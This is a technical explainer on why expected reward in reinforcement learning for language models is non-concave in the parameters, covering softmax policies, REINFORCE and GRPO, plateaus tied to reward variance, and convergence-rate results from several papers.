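# Why the non-concave reward objective makes reinforcement learning for language models hard to analyse

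## Expected reward, softmax policies and what a convergence proof needs

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces responses to prompts, a scoring rule assigns each response a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The optimiser uses a form of gradient ascent, repeatedly moving the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the average score fastest.

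Mathematicians understand gradient ascent well on concave functions, whose graphs are shaped like a single dome. A language model's average score is not a concave function of its parameters, so the classical theorems do not apply. Determining whether training reaches the best available model, or how long that takes, requires a separate proof. Such proofs exist, mostly for models much simpler than those in use.

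### Prompts, responses and rewards

A prompt x is the text a model receives, and a response y is the text it produces. Both are sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments in the model's fixed vocabulary. The reward r(x, y) is a single number for the complete response, and it has two common sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model, the reward model, on human judgements of which of two responses is better, and use its output as the reward. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the response, for instance by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of InstructGPT, an influential early OpenAI model, trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000. The open model Tülu 3 used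 only about 10,000 prompts for its stage with verifiable rewards.

Convergence theory mostly treats the reward as a fixed, bounded function and does not address whether it measures the right thing. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a partial exception because it tracks both the learned reward and the unknown "ground truth" reward it stands in for.

The policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ responds to x with y. The expected reward is then

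J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ],

where the average runs over prompts x from the training set and responses y sampled from the policy. If a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, J is the model's success rate. A model that solves half of its prompts nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten has J = 0.5. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call a policy ε-optimal when its J lies within ε of J*, the highest expected reward that any distribution over responses could attain. With right-or-wrong rewards, ε = 0.01 means one percentage point of success rate.

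### From token scores to whole responses

At each position in a response the network computes one real number, a logit, for every token v in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), with the sum over all tokens w.

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, and no finite logits give any token a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The model samples a token, appends it to the text and computes fresh logits for the next position. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of next-token softmaxes:

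π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Long products get small quickly. A response of 1,000 tokens, each of which had probability 0.99, has a probability of about 0.00004.

Reinforcement learning developed around problems with many steps, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, where each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place. The usual model for these problems is the Markov decision process, which has states, actions and rules for moving between states. Text generation fits that model if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. It can also be described more simply by treating the whole response as one action. *REBEL* (2024) does this because the chosen token fully determines the next state, and *Back to Basics* (2024) does it because the reward arrives only once the response is complete. The policy then receives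 a prompt, picks one response from a very large set and collects one reward, and the episode ends. Theorists call this a contextual bandit.

For a single response, the change of view does not alter J, but it makes the number of actions exponential in the length of the response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of length 1,000.

Huang and colleagues present the bandit view as an abstraction of one-shot reasoning, in which the model answers once. A model that works as an agent calls tools and reads their output, so its surroundings supply part of the text. This requires a multi-step description. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) covers Markov decision processes in general, with the bandit as a one-step special case. Much of the theory written specifically for language models covers only the bandit case.

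### The policy gradient and REINFORCE

For one prompt, J is the sum of π(y | x) r(x, y) over all responses, and only the factor π depends on the parameters. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, by the chain rule. Substituting this turns the gradient of the sum back into an average over the policy's own responses:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ].

This is the policy gradient. The vector ∇ log π(y | x) points in the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable, and the reward sets how far to move. The full sum has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ terms, too many to compute, but we can estimate it by averaging over a few hundred sampled responses. The formula doesn't contain a derivative of the reward, so a pass or fail from a checking program is enough.

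REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992, follows directly. It samples responses, scores them, estimates the policy gradient from the sample and moves the parameters along that estimate in a step scaled by the learning rate α. Theoretical papers often use the same name for the idealised update with the exact gradient, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), as Huang and colleagues do.

The sampled gradient is noisy. A standard remedy is to subtract from the reward a baseline, a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the response. This leaves the average gradient unchanged: the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters, so ∇ log π averages to zero under the policy, and a constant multiple of it does too. The most natural baseline is the policy's current expected reward on that prompt. The difference

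A(x, y) = r(x, y) − E[ r(x, y′) ], with y′ also sampled from the policy,

is the advantage of the response. If the policy solves a problem one time in four, a correct response has advantage 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.

Most large training runs have used descendants of REINFORCE. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes its baseline from a learned value function and clips the objective, so that a batch of samples stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved a set proportion in the desired direction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline. It then divides each reward's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a variant of GRPO without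 the division and makes one update per batch, which reduces the method to REINFORCE with the group average as baseline. Theorems about REINFORCE are therefore still relevant to current practice.

Many recipes also subtract a penalty from J for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

J(θ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ].

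The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If a policy moves from even odds between two responses to a 90–10 split, its divergence from the original is 0.37, and the penalty is this number multiplied by the coefficient β. The penalty discourages the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward and helps it keep abilities from earlier training. It has become less common, and Lambert reports that many adaptations for reasoning tasks switch it off. Including the penalty does little to settle the convergence question, because the penalised objective is still non-concave, as Razin and colleagues note even for the simplest softmax policies.

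### What concavity provides

A function f is concave if the straight line between any two points of its graph never rises above the graph. A differentiable concave function also never rises above any of its tangent planes:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x) · (y − x).

*Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) derives the corresponding inequality for convex functions, since optimisation textbooks usually minimise. Negating a convex function makes it concave, so the results carry over to maximisation with the inequalities reversed.

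A global maximum is a point where f is at least as high as anywhere else, and a local maximum is a point where f is at least as high as at nearby points. The gradient is zero at a stationary point, so gradient ascent stops there. Maxima are stationary points, but so are minima and saddle points. From a saddle point, f rises in some directions and falls in others. The function is L-smooth if its gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points, which limits how abruptly the gradient can change.

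Suppose first only that f is L-smooth and bounded above by f*. Each step of gradient ascent with learning rate 1/L then raises f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L), which follows from the descent lemma that Weissmann (2026) proves in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*. All the steps together can raise f by at most f* − f(x₀), where x₀ is the starting point. So after k steps, at least one of the points visited has a squared gradient norm of at most 2L(f* − f(x₀))/k.

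That is a nearly stationary point, and the argument does not show how high the objective is there. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states that reaching a gradient of length ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, and describes convergence to a stationary point as the best that theory may offer without further assumptions. According to *Convergence guarantees for a class of non-convex and non-smooth optimization problems* (2018), earlier work proved that no method using only function values and gradients can guarantee a better order for smooth functions in general.

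Now suppose that f is concave as well and has a maximum at distance D from the starting point. Gradient ascent with this learning rate never increases that distance. Write δ for the remaining gap, f* minus the current height. The tangent inequality, applied at the current point and the maximum, gives δ ≤ D‖∇f‖, so a point well below the top must have a substantial gradient. Each step therefore shrinks the gap by at least δ²/(2LD²), and a gap that shrinks in this way falls in proportion to 1/k. Weissmann's full proof, by a slightly different route, yields

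δ ≤ LD²/(2k) after k steps.

With L = 1 and D = 10, the bound reaches 0.01 after 5,000 steps. The number of parameters does not appear in it.

This reasoning fails for expected reward for two reasons. First, J is not concave, as the next section proves, so a small gradient doesn't imply a small gap. Second, there may be no maximum from which to measure D. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a softmax policy approaches the optimal, deterministic policy only as its parameters go to infinity. If one of two responses is better, no finite logit lead gives it probability 1. A lead of 5 gives 0.9933, and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995.

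The remaining guarantee, which Agarwal and colleagues call the "folklore guarantee", is that policy gradient methods converge to a stationary point, given adequate smoothness and exact or unbiased gradients of controlled variance. Weissmann's capture theorem shows that gradient ascent, once close enough to an isolated local maximum, stays nearby and converges to it, however low the reward there. Under suitable regularity conditions, gradient ascent from a random start with a small enough constant learning rate will, with probability one, not converge to a saddle point that has a direction of upward curvature, but this result doesn't limit how long it may stay near one.

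### Reaching the optimum, speed and samples

Convergence theorems for J differ in what they establish, and it is easy to read more into one than it contains.

Whether training reaches the optimum depends partly on how the theorem defines the optimum. J* is the maximum over all possible distributions on responses, and a network with a given architecture may be unable to represent the best distribution. Agarwal and colleagues therefore separate policy classes that contain an optimal policy from restricted classes, where the most one can hope for is to match the best policy in the class.

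A proof that J tends to J* in the limit of infinitely many steps does not show how many steps are needed to get close to J*. That requires a convergence rate, which bounds the number of steps that bring the policy within ε of the optimum. Some papers state their bounds in continuous time, for gradient flow, the path dθ/dt = ∇J(θ) that gradient ascent follows in the limit as the learning rate goes to zero. A later section considers what that idealisation leaves out.

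A bound on steps may also assume the exact gradient, in which case it doesn't show how many sampled responses training requires. Even for smooth concave functions, the table in Garrigos and Gower gives a number of steps proportional to 1/ε with exact gradients and to 1/ε² with sampled ones, so at ε = 0.01 the factors are 100 and 10,000. Their setting is also simpler than reinforcement learning because the samples come from a fixed distribution. A language model under training samples from its own policy, so every update changes the data for the next one. Huang and colleagues therefore count gradient steps and sampled responses separately.

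## Why expected reward is not concave in the parameters

Computing a language model's expected reward J from its parameters takes four steps. The network produces logits, softmax converts them to token probabilities, multiplying these gives the probability of each response, and J is the average reward over responses. The averaging preserves concavity, but each of the earlier steps can destroy it, and softmax does so even when there are only two possible responses.

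### Averaging over whole responses

For a single prompt, each response has a fixed reward, so J is a linear function of the response probabilities. For example, if one policy has an expected reward of 0.2 and another 0.6, tossing a fair coin to choose which one generates the whole response gives an expected reward of 0.4. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves this linearity for the choice of a single token, and adds that some deterministic distribution always attains the maximum.

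Expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, and linear functions are concave because the straight line between two points of the graph lies in the graph. If an optimiser could set the probabilities directly, the classical theorems would apply, though the solution would clearly be to give all the probability to a response with the highest reward. Training can't work this way, since there may be 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ probabilities to set. It adjusts the model's parameters instead, and a function that is concave in the probabilities need not be concave in the parameters.

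### What softmax does to a straight line

Take one prompt with two possible responses, a correct one with reward 1 and an incorrect one with reward 0. Let z be the logit of the correct response minus the logit of the incorrect one. Softmax gives the correct response the probability

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and J equals p. The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Its slope is p(1 − p), and differentiating once more gives

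J″(z) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

This is positive when p is below one half, so the left half of the S is convex, while the right half is concave.

At z = −4, −2 and 0, J is about 0.018, 0.119 and 0.5. If J were concave, its value at the midpoint, z = −2, would be at least the average of its values at the two ends. That average is about 0.259, more than twice 0.119, so J is not concave.

The tangent inequality, which links a small gradient to a small remaining gap, fails for J. At z = −10 the slope of J is about 0.000045. A concave function with that slope could rise by at most 0.0007 over the next 15 units of z, but J rises from 0.00005 to 0.993.

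With more than two responses, the simplest case is a tabular policy, a softmax policy in which every complete response to every prompt has its own free logit. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) compute all the second derivatives of J for such a policy in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. If a response has probability p and advantage A, the second derivative with respect to its logit is p(1 − 2p)A. This is positive for every better-than-average response with a probability below one half. A long response from a language model rarely has a probability near one half, so J curves upwards in the logits of almost all the responses that training is meant to make more likely.

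Mei and colleagues also give a numerical counterexample to concavity. Three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. With all logits at zero, the policy is uniform and the expected reward J is 0.6667. With logits of ln 9, ln 16 and ln 25, the probabilities are 0.18, 0.32 and 0.50, and J is 0.5180. The midpoint between these two sets of logits is ln 3, ln 4 and ln 5, which gives probabilities of 3/12, 4/12 and 5/12 and a J of 0.5917. This is slightly below 0.5923, the average of J at the two ends. A concave function is never below that average at the midpoint, so J is not concave.

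Their proposition states only that J is non-concave on some problems, but a short argument shows that it is non-concave on practically all of them. If a concave function of unrestricted parameters has a non-zero slope at some point, its tangent there falls to minus infinity in one direction. The function can't rise above its tangent, so it also falls without limit. J always stays between the lowest and highest reward, so it can be concave only if it is constant. The only property of softmax this argument uses is that the parameters can take any real values, so it also covers neural networks.

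### Entropy and KL terms

Besides the KL penalty, J often includes an entropy bonus, τ times the entropy −Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x), which is largest when all responses are equally likely. Entropy and the negative KL divergence are both strictly concave in the response probabilities. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so adding either term makes the objective strictly concave in them, with a single maximum.

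The objective with a KL penalty is still non-concave in the logits, and Mei and colleagues note the same for entropy regularisation. A bounded function can be concave over the whole space of logits only if it is constant. With K possible responses, entropy lies between 0 and log K, and the KL divergence can't exceed log(1/q), where q is the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response. The penalised objective is therefore bounded, and it isn't constant, so it can't be concave.

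In the two-response example with τ = 0.1, the values at z = −4, −2 and 0 become 0.027, 0.156 and 0.569. The middle value is still far below the average of the other two, 0.298. The bonus does move the maximum, from infinity to z = 1/τ = 10.

### Responses made of several tokens

Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 only if the model picks the right token twice in a row, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The expected reward is then J = p₁p₂, which is not concave even in the token probabilities, before considering the softmax. If both probabilities equal p, J is p², which curves upwards. But J curves downwards if p₁ rises while p₂ falls by the same amount, so the surface is a saddle.

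Agarwal and colleagues use this structure to prove that the value of a policy is non-concave in general Markov decision processes. In their example, an agent starts in one state and can go up or right. Going right leads to a second state with the same two options, and only going up from there earns the reward r. The expected reward is r times the probability of going right in the first state times the probability of going up in the second.

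Three policies show that expected reward is not concave in the parameters. The first takes each rewarded action with probability 3/4 and has value 9r/16. The second takes each with probability 1/4 and has value r/16. The third, midway between them, takes each with probability 1/2 and has value 4r/16. If expected reward were concave, the third policy's value would be at least the average of the other two, which is 5r/16. The example works whether the parameters are probabilities or logits, because the rewarded actions have log-odds of log 3 under the first policy and −log 3 under the second, and these average to zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1/2.

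This is consistent with J being linear in the probabilities of whole responses, because policies can be mixed in two ways. Tossing a coin once and following the chosen policy to the end averages the response probabilities and gives 5r/16. Averaging the token probabilities is the same as tossing a new coin at every token, so some responses begin under the good policy and continue under the poor one, which lowers the value to 4r/16. J curves upwards when tokens are useful only in combination, because raising the probability of one increases the gain from raising the others.

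Longer responses extend the region where expected reward, J, is convex. Suppose a correct response needs n tokens and one parameter z controls them all, so that each has probability σ(z) and J = σ(z)ⁿ. The second derivative of J is positive until the probability of each token reaches n/(n + 1). For n = 100 this threshold is 0.990, where the model produces the whole response correctly 37% of the time.

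### Logits that are not linear in the weights

So far the logits have been the parameters. In a language model, the logits are the output of a network with many layers, in which weights multiply the results of other weights. The simplest example has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a logit difference of z = w₁w₂. The settings (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give z = 4 and a success rate of 0.982. At their midpoint, (0, 0), z is 0 and the success rate is 0.5.

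That midpoint is also a stationary point. J rises if the two weights move away from zero with the same sign and falls if they move with opposite signs, so the midpoint is a saddle point at ordinary parameter values.

Much of the theory removes this step by assuming a linear softmax policy, also called a log-linear policy. Each logit is the dot product of trainable weights and a fixed feature vector for the prompt and response. Huang and colleagues describe this as a model of fine-tuning on a pretrained network's frozen features. A tabular policy is the special case in which each response has its own feature.

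### The same policies under supervised training

Pretraining shares the non-concavity caused by a network's layers, but not the part caused by softmax. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the training text. For a linear softmax policy, cross-entropy is convex, so the log-probability is concave, but expected reward is not concave. Huang and colleagues conclude that the non-concavity caused by softmax belongs to the reinforcement learning objective and not to the policy class.

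The reason is visible in the formula for the log-probability of one response y with logit θ(y):

log π(y) = θ(y) − log Σ exp(θ(y′)), with the sum over all responses y′.

The first term is linear. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex because its second derivative along any direction is the variance, under the policy, of the changes in the logits, and a variance is never negative. Subtracting a convex function from a linear one gives a concave function, which stays concave when the logits are linear functions of some weights. The logarithm also turns a product of token probabilities into a sum of their logarithms, so multiplying probabilities does not break concavity here as it did in the two-token example.

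In the two-response example, log p takes the values −4.02, −2.13 and −0.69 at z = −4, −2 and 0. The middle value now lies above the average of the other two, −2.36. The argument from boundedness doesn't apply to log p either, because log p falls to minus infinity as p goes to zero.

Chen, Gummadi and colleagues (2019), in *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making*, study problems in which the rewards of all actions are known, so no exploration is needed. They prove that even then, expected reward can have plateaus far from the optimum and exponentially many local maxima. Classification is a special case in which the correct label has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, so expected reward is expected accuracy. Practitioners instead train classifiers on the log-probability of the correct label. Chen and colleagues compared the two objectives on MNIST, a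 standard set of images of handwritten digits, and found that training on log-probability gave better expected accuracy on the training images than training on expected accuracy itself.

The difference appeared on the training images, so it can't come from better generalisation. Optimising the intended objective directly got stuck at worse values of that objective. The experiment used small classifiers, not language models, but it isolates the effect of the objective's shape well. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) reports a similar contrast for policies trained on logged data from an earlier policy. For linear softmax policies, a weighted log-likelihood is concave, whereas objectives linear in the action probabilities have long plateaus and many poor local maxima.

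### Several correct responses

Reinforcement learning could in principle maximise the logarithm of the success rate too. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that some familiar algorithms already come close to this. With right-or-wrong rewards, each algorithm they analyse performs gradient ascent on an increasing function of p, the total probability of correct responses. The function is p itself for plain REINFORCE, approximately log p for fine-tuning on the correct responses in a sample, and approximately the arcsine of √p for GRPO.

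For a single prompt, the same policy is best under all of these transformations, but they differ in shape. The table applies them to the two-response example, with GRPO in an idealised form that uses the exact mean and standard deviation of the reward.

| Objective | Slope in z | Slope at p = 0.018 | Shape below p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (REINFORCE) | p(1 − p) | 0.018 | curves upwards |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO) | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.133 | curves upwards |
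| log p | 1 − p | 0.982 | curves downwards |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the objective much steeper at low success rates, but only the logarithm makes it concave.

Even the logarithm of the success rate is concave in the logits only when a single response is correct. When several are correct, the success rate is the sum of their probabilities, and its logarithm is the difference between two convex functions, the log-sum-exp of the correct responses' logits and the log-sum-exp of all responses' logits. Its second derivative along a given direction is the variance of the logit changes among correct responses minus their variance among all responses. The logarithm is therefore not concave when the logit changes vary more among correct responses than among all responses.

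For example, suppose that two of three responses are correct. Logits of 2 and −2 for the correct responses and 0 for the wrong one give a success rate of 0.883. Swapping the logits of the two correct responses leaves the success rate unchanged. Midway between these two settings, all logits are zero and the success rate is only 0.667. Each of the original policies strongly favours a different correct response, and averaging their logits cancels both preferences.

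In nearly all reasoning tasks, many chains of thought lead to the same final answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the success rate p as the total probability of the chains that reach the correct answer, and argues that log p is the principled objective. Davis and Recht disagree. They point out that log p is a true likelihood only when there is one correct answer, and they see no reason to prefer any transformation of p to p itself, though they accept that the choice may affect optimisation.

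There is a practical obstacle as well. The gradient of log p is an average over correct responses only, and a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts rarely produces one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* therefore truncates a series for the logarithm,

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …,

after T terms. One term gives expected reward, apart from a constant, and N sampled responses per prompt provide an unbiased gradient for T = N. Any finite number of terms has a lower limit, however, so the truncated objective is non-concave in the logits even when there is just one correct response.

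### Plateaus instead of false peaks

A non-concave function can mislead gradient ascent with local maxima below the best value, or slow it down on plateaus, regions that are almost flat. For tabular policies only plateaus can occur at finite logits. The derivative of J with respect to the logit of a response y is

∂J/∂θ(y) = π(y) A(y),

multiplied by the probability of the prompt if there are several. Because π(y) is never exactly zero, every advantage would have to be zero at a stationary point, which means that every response would have the same reward. If any two rewards differ, J has no stationary point at finite logits, and hence no local maximum, local minimum or saddle point there.

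The result depends on each response having its own logit. When responses share parameters, a change that helps one response may harm another, and even linear softmax policies can have the local maxima that Chen and colleagues found. The absence of stationary points also does not prove that a tabular policy reaches the optimum, because the logits could still drift towards infinity in a direction that makes the policy settle on an inferior response. Ruling this out takes a separate proof.

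The formula also shows where the plateaus are. Each derivative contains the factor π(y), so a response with a tiny probability contributes almost nothing to the gradient, however large its advantage. A response with a probability close to 1 also contributes little, because its reward is almost equal to the average and its advantage is therefore near zero. Agarwal and colleagues observe that any nearly deterministic softmax policy has a gradient close to zero, whether or not its most likely response is the right one.

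With the rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 from the earlier example, a policy that gives the second-best response a probability of 0.998 and each of the others 0.001 has an expected reward of 0.8993, about 0.1 below the maximum. The derivatives of the expected reward with respect to the three logits are 0.0001, 0.0007 and −0.0008. Gradient ascent therefore mainly moves probability from the worst response to the second best, and it raises the best response's logit more slowly than the second-best response's.

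## Flat regions far from the optimum

The gradient of the expected reward J can be tiny while J is still low. Its size depends on the reward variance, meaning how much the reward varies across responses sampled from the current policy for one prompt. If nearly all of those responses get the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low.

### Reward variance limits the gradient

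For a tabular policy the link follows from the derivative in the previous section, probability times advantage, which takes one line to derive. Raising the logit of a response y by a small amount raises π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers every other probability π(y′) at the rate π(y)π(y′). Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives

∂J/∂θ(y) = π(y) r(y) − π(y) Σ π(y′) r(y′) = π(y) A(y),

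where the sum covers all responses, including y.

The absolute values of these derivatives add up to the average size of the advantage under the policy. An average size is never larger than the square root of the average square, and the average squared advantage is the reward variance. The length of a vector is never larger than the sum of its entries' absolute values, so

‖∇J‖ ≤ √Var(r).

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its reward variance is about 0.0001 and the gradient for that problem has length at most 0.01. The length can be far smaller, such as 0.00014 when there are only two possible responses.

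A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts has the same reward variance as one that succeeds once in 10,000, so we can't tell from the length of the gradient whether a policy is nearly perfect or nearly useless. Reward variance can also be low when a model's responses are varied. A model that spread its probability evenly over a million different wrong proofs would have zero reward variance. Agarwal and colleagues found that nearly deterministic policies have gradients close to zero, but these policies are a special case, and an uncommon one for language models, which rarely put almost all their probability on one response.

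### How long a plateau lasts

The example with one correct and one incorrect response shows what a small gradient costs in time. Give each response its own logit and let p be the probability of the correct one. Under gradient flow the correct logit rises at the rate p(1 − p) and the incorrect one falls at the same rate, so their difference z grows at the rate 2p(1 − p). Softmax turns a change in z into a change in p that is p(1 − p) times as large. Together,

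dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)².

At a low success rate one factor of p comes from the gradient and the other from softmax. Integrating from a starting probability p to one half gives a time of

1/(2p) − 1/(2(1 − p)) + ln((1 − p)/p).

The climb takes about 506 units of time from p = 0.001 and about 500,000 from p = 0.000001. In the first case, the success rate takes 452 of the 506 units to reach 1%. At a small learning rate α, one unit of time corresponds to 1/α steps, so the climb from 0.001 takes roughly 5,000 steps with α = 0.1.

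Gradient flow on log p removes the factor of p that came from the gradient, so dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)². The idealised form of GRPO from the previous section lies between gradient flow on p and gradient flow on log p.

| Starting success rate | Time to reach 1/2 on p | On 2 arcsin √p (GRPO) | On log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 506 | 32 | 4 |
| 0.000001 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 7 |

When the starting probability is a thousand times smaller, training on plain expected reward takes about a thousand times as long, while training on the log-probability takes less than twice as long. This comparison is unfairly favourable to the log-probability, because computing its gradient requires knowing a correct response in advance, as in supervised training. GRPO also has a practical limit, because at a success rate of 0.001, 98% of groups of 16 sampled responses contain no correct one and so provide no gradient.

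Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar separation between reinforcement learning and supervised training for linear models trained with a small learning rate on inputs with orthogonal feature vectors. To make the correct label the most likely one, reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of one over the initial reward variance, while supervised training takes at most on the order of the logarithm of one over the initial reward standard deviation.

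### The bound for neural networks

The main theorem of the same paper covers any model that produces tokens one at a time through a softmax, including transformers of any size. For rewards between −1 and 1, it states that

‖∇J‖ ≤ 6nG · σ^(2/3),

where J is the expected reward on one prompt, σ is the standard deviation of the reward and n is the maximum response length. G measures how strongly the logits can respond to the parameters. Formally, it is the largest norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters.

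The published proof separates responses whose rewards are close to the average from those whose rewards are far from it. The close responses' contributions to the gradient nearly cancel, and the far responses are improbable. A shorter argument gives a slightly tighter bound. The policy gradient is the average of A(x, y)∇ log π(y | x), where A is the advantage, and each of the n tokens adds at most 2G to the length of ∇ log π(y | x). The average size of the advantage is at most σ, so the length of the gradient is at most 2nGσ.

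Neither bound assumes anything about the network except that its logits are differentiable. The bounds hold at every parameter setting and for exact gradients, so drawing more samples cannot make the gradient larger.

PPO has the same problem, because its gradient equals that of expected reward at the start of each iteration, and Razin and colleagues show that the two stay close as long as the policy stays close to the one that generated the samples. Neither Adam, the optimiser in common use, nor a larger learning rate solves it. Adam rescales each parameter's update according to the size of recent gradients, but both methods act on the gradient of a whole batch. If some prompts in the batch have high reward variance and others almost none, the first group still determines the direction of the update.

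### Why the gradient stays small

A proof that training is slow must show that the second and higher derivatives are small, as well as the gradient at the start. A function can be almost level at one point and steep a short distance away, in which case gradient ascent would leave the level part quickly.

In the two-response example, the derivatives of the expected reward with respect to z all contain the factor p(1 − p). The second derivative is never larger in size than the slope, so the slope grows by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, for each unit that z moves. If the slope is 0.000001 at some point, for example, it stays below 0.000003 within one unit of z in either direction.

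For general networks, Razin and colleagues' 2025 paper on reward models tracks the reward variance V, averaged over the training prompts, instead of individual derivatives. The gradient of V is an average of squared advantages times ∇ log π, so its length is at most 2nG times V. The parameters move at a speed equal to the length of the gradient of the expected reward, which is at most a constant times V^(1/3). Multiplying the two bounds shows that V grows at a rate of at most a constant times V^(4/3). If V is 10⁻⁶, V^(4/3) is 10⁻⁸.

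The result is their Theorem 1. Under gradient flow without a KL penalty, the time needed to raise expected reward by Δ is at least

(1 − e^(−Δ/9)) / (8n²G²) · V^(−1/3),

where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. With a KL penalty the constant changes but the power of V does not. The gain Δ can refer to any prompt and any bounded reward function, so training on a learned reward with low variance slows progress on the true reward too.

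The exponent −1/3 comes from the published gradient bound. Using the tighter bound 2nGσ in the same argument gives −1/2, which the paper proves separately for tabular policies. Even the tabular result understates the delay in the two-response example. Starting from p = 0.001, it gives a lower bound of 14 units of time, but the true time is 506. Starting from p = 0.000001, the lower bound is 442 and the true time is about 500,000.

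For a real model, the constants make the bound weak. With n = 1,000, G = 1, Δ = 0.1 and V = 10⁻⁶, the theorem guarantees only that training takes at least about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ units of time, which is less than one step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The theorem describes how the minimum time scales with the variance, but it can't predict the length of a training run. G is the largest value the Jacobian norm reaches during training, so a network whose logits became much more sensitive could escape the flat region sooner. The paper acknowledges this possibility but argues from experiments that it does not solve the problem in practice.

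*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes the same flatness by comparing two reward functions that differ only on responses the initial policy almost never produces. For a linear softmax policy under gradient flow with exact gradients, the two training runs stay close together for longer the less probable those responses are. Early in training, a very improbable correct response therefore has almost no more influence than if its reward were zero. The exact gradient includes every response, so the usual explanation, that a model can't learn from a response it never draws, doesn't apply here.

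### Experiments on flat prompts

Razin and colleagues looked for flat prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with almost no reward variance and a poor average reward. In NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer questions about a passage, the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, and its continuations all scored about equally badly.

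Reinforcement learning changed the reward less on prompts whose reward initially had a small standard deviation. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the change in that reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training. Poor sampling could still explain this, so the researchers built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained a network to spread its probability over several random labels for each input. They then rewarded a single label, which for some inputs was not among the earlier ones. On those inputs, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients and Adam, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum.

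Common remedies did not help on NarrativeQA. Reinforcement learning with default settings reached an average training reward of 0.101. Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher lowered it to between 0.012 and 0.053, and neither a higher sampling temperature nor an entropy bonus beat the default. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.537. A supervised phase with only 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual steps led to 96% of the final reward obtained with the full phase. Apparently, a few examples can make good responses probable enough to affect the gradient noticeably.

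Razin and colleagues (2025) varied the reward function instead of the prompts. Their main policy was the language model Pythia-2.8B after supervised fine-tuning, and a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs sampled from the policy and pairs from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between true rewards while preserving their order, so it had perfect accuracy (it ranked every pair of responses as the true reward did) but low variance. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained the policy on each with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

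| Reward used for training | Reward variance at the start | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| Trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 |

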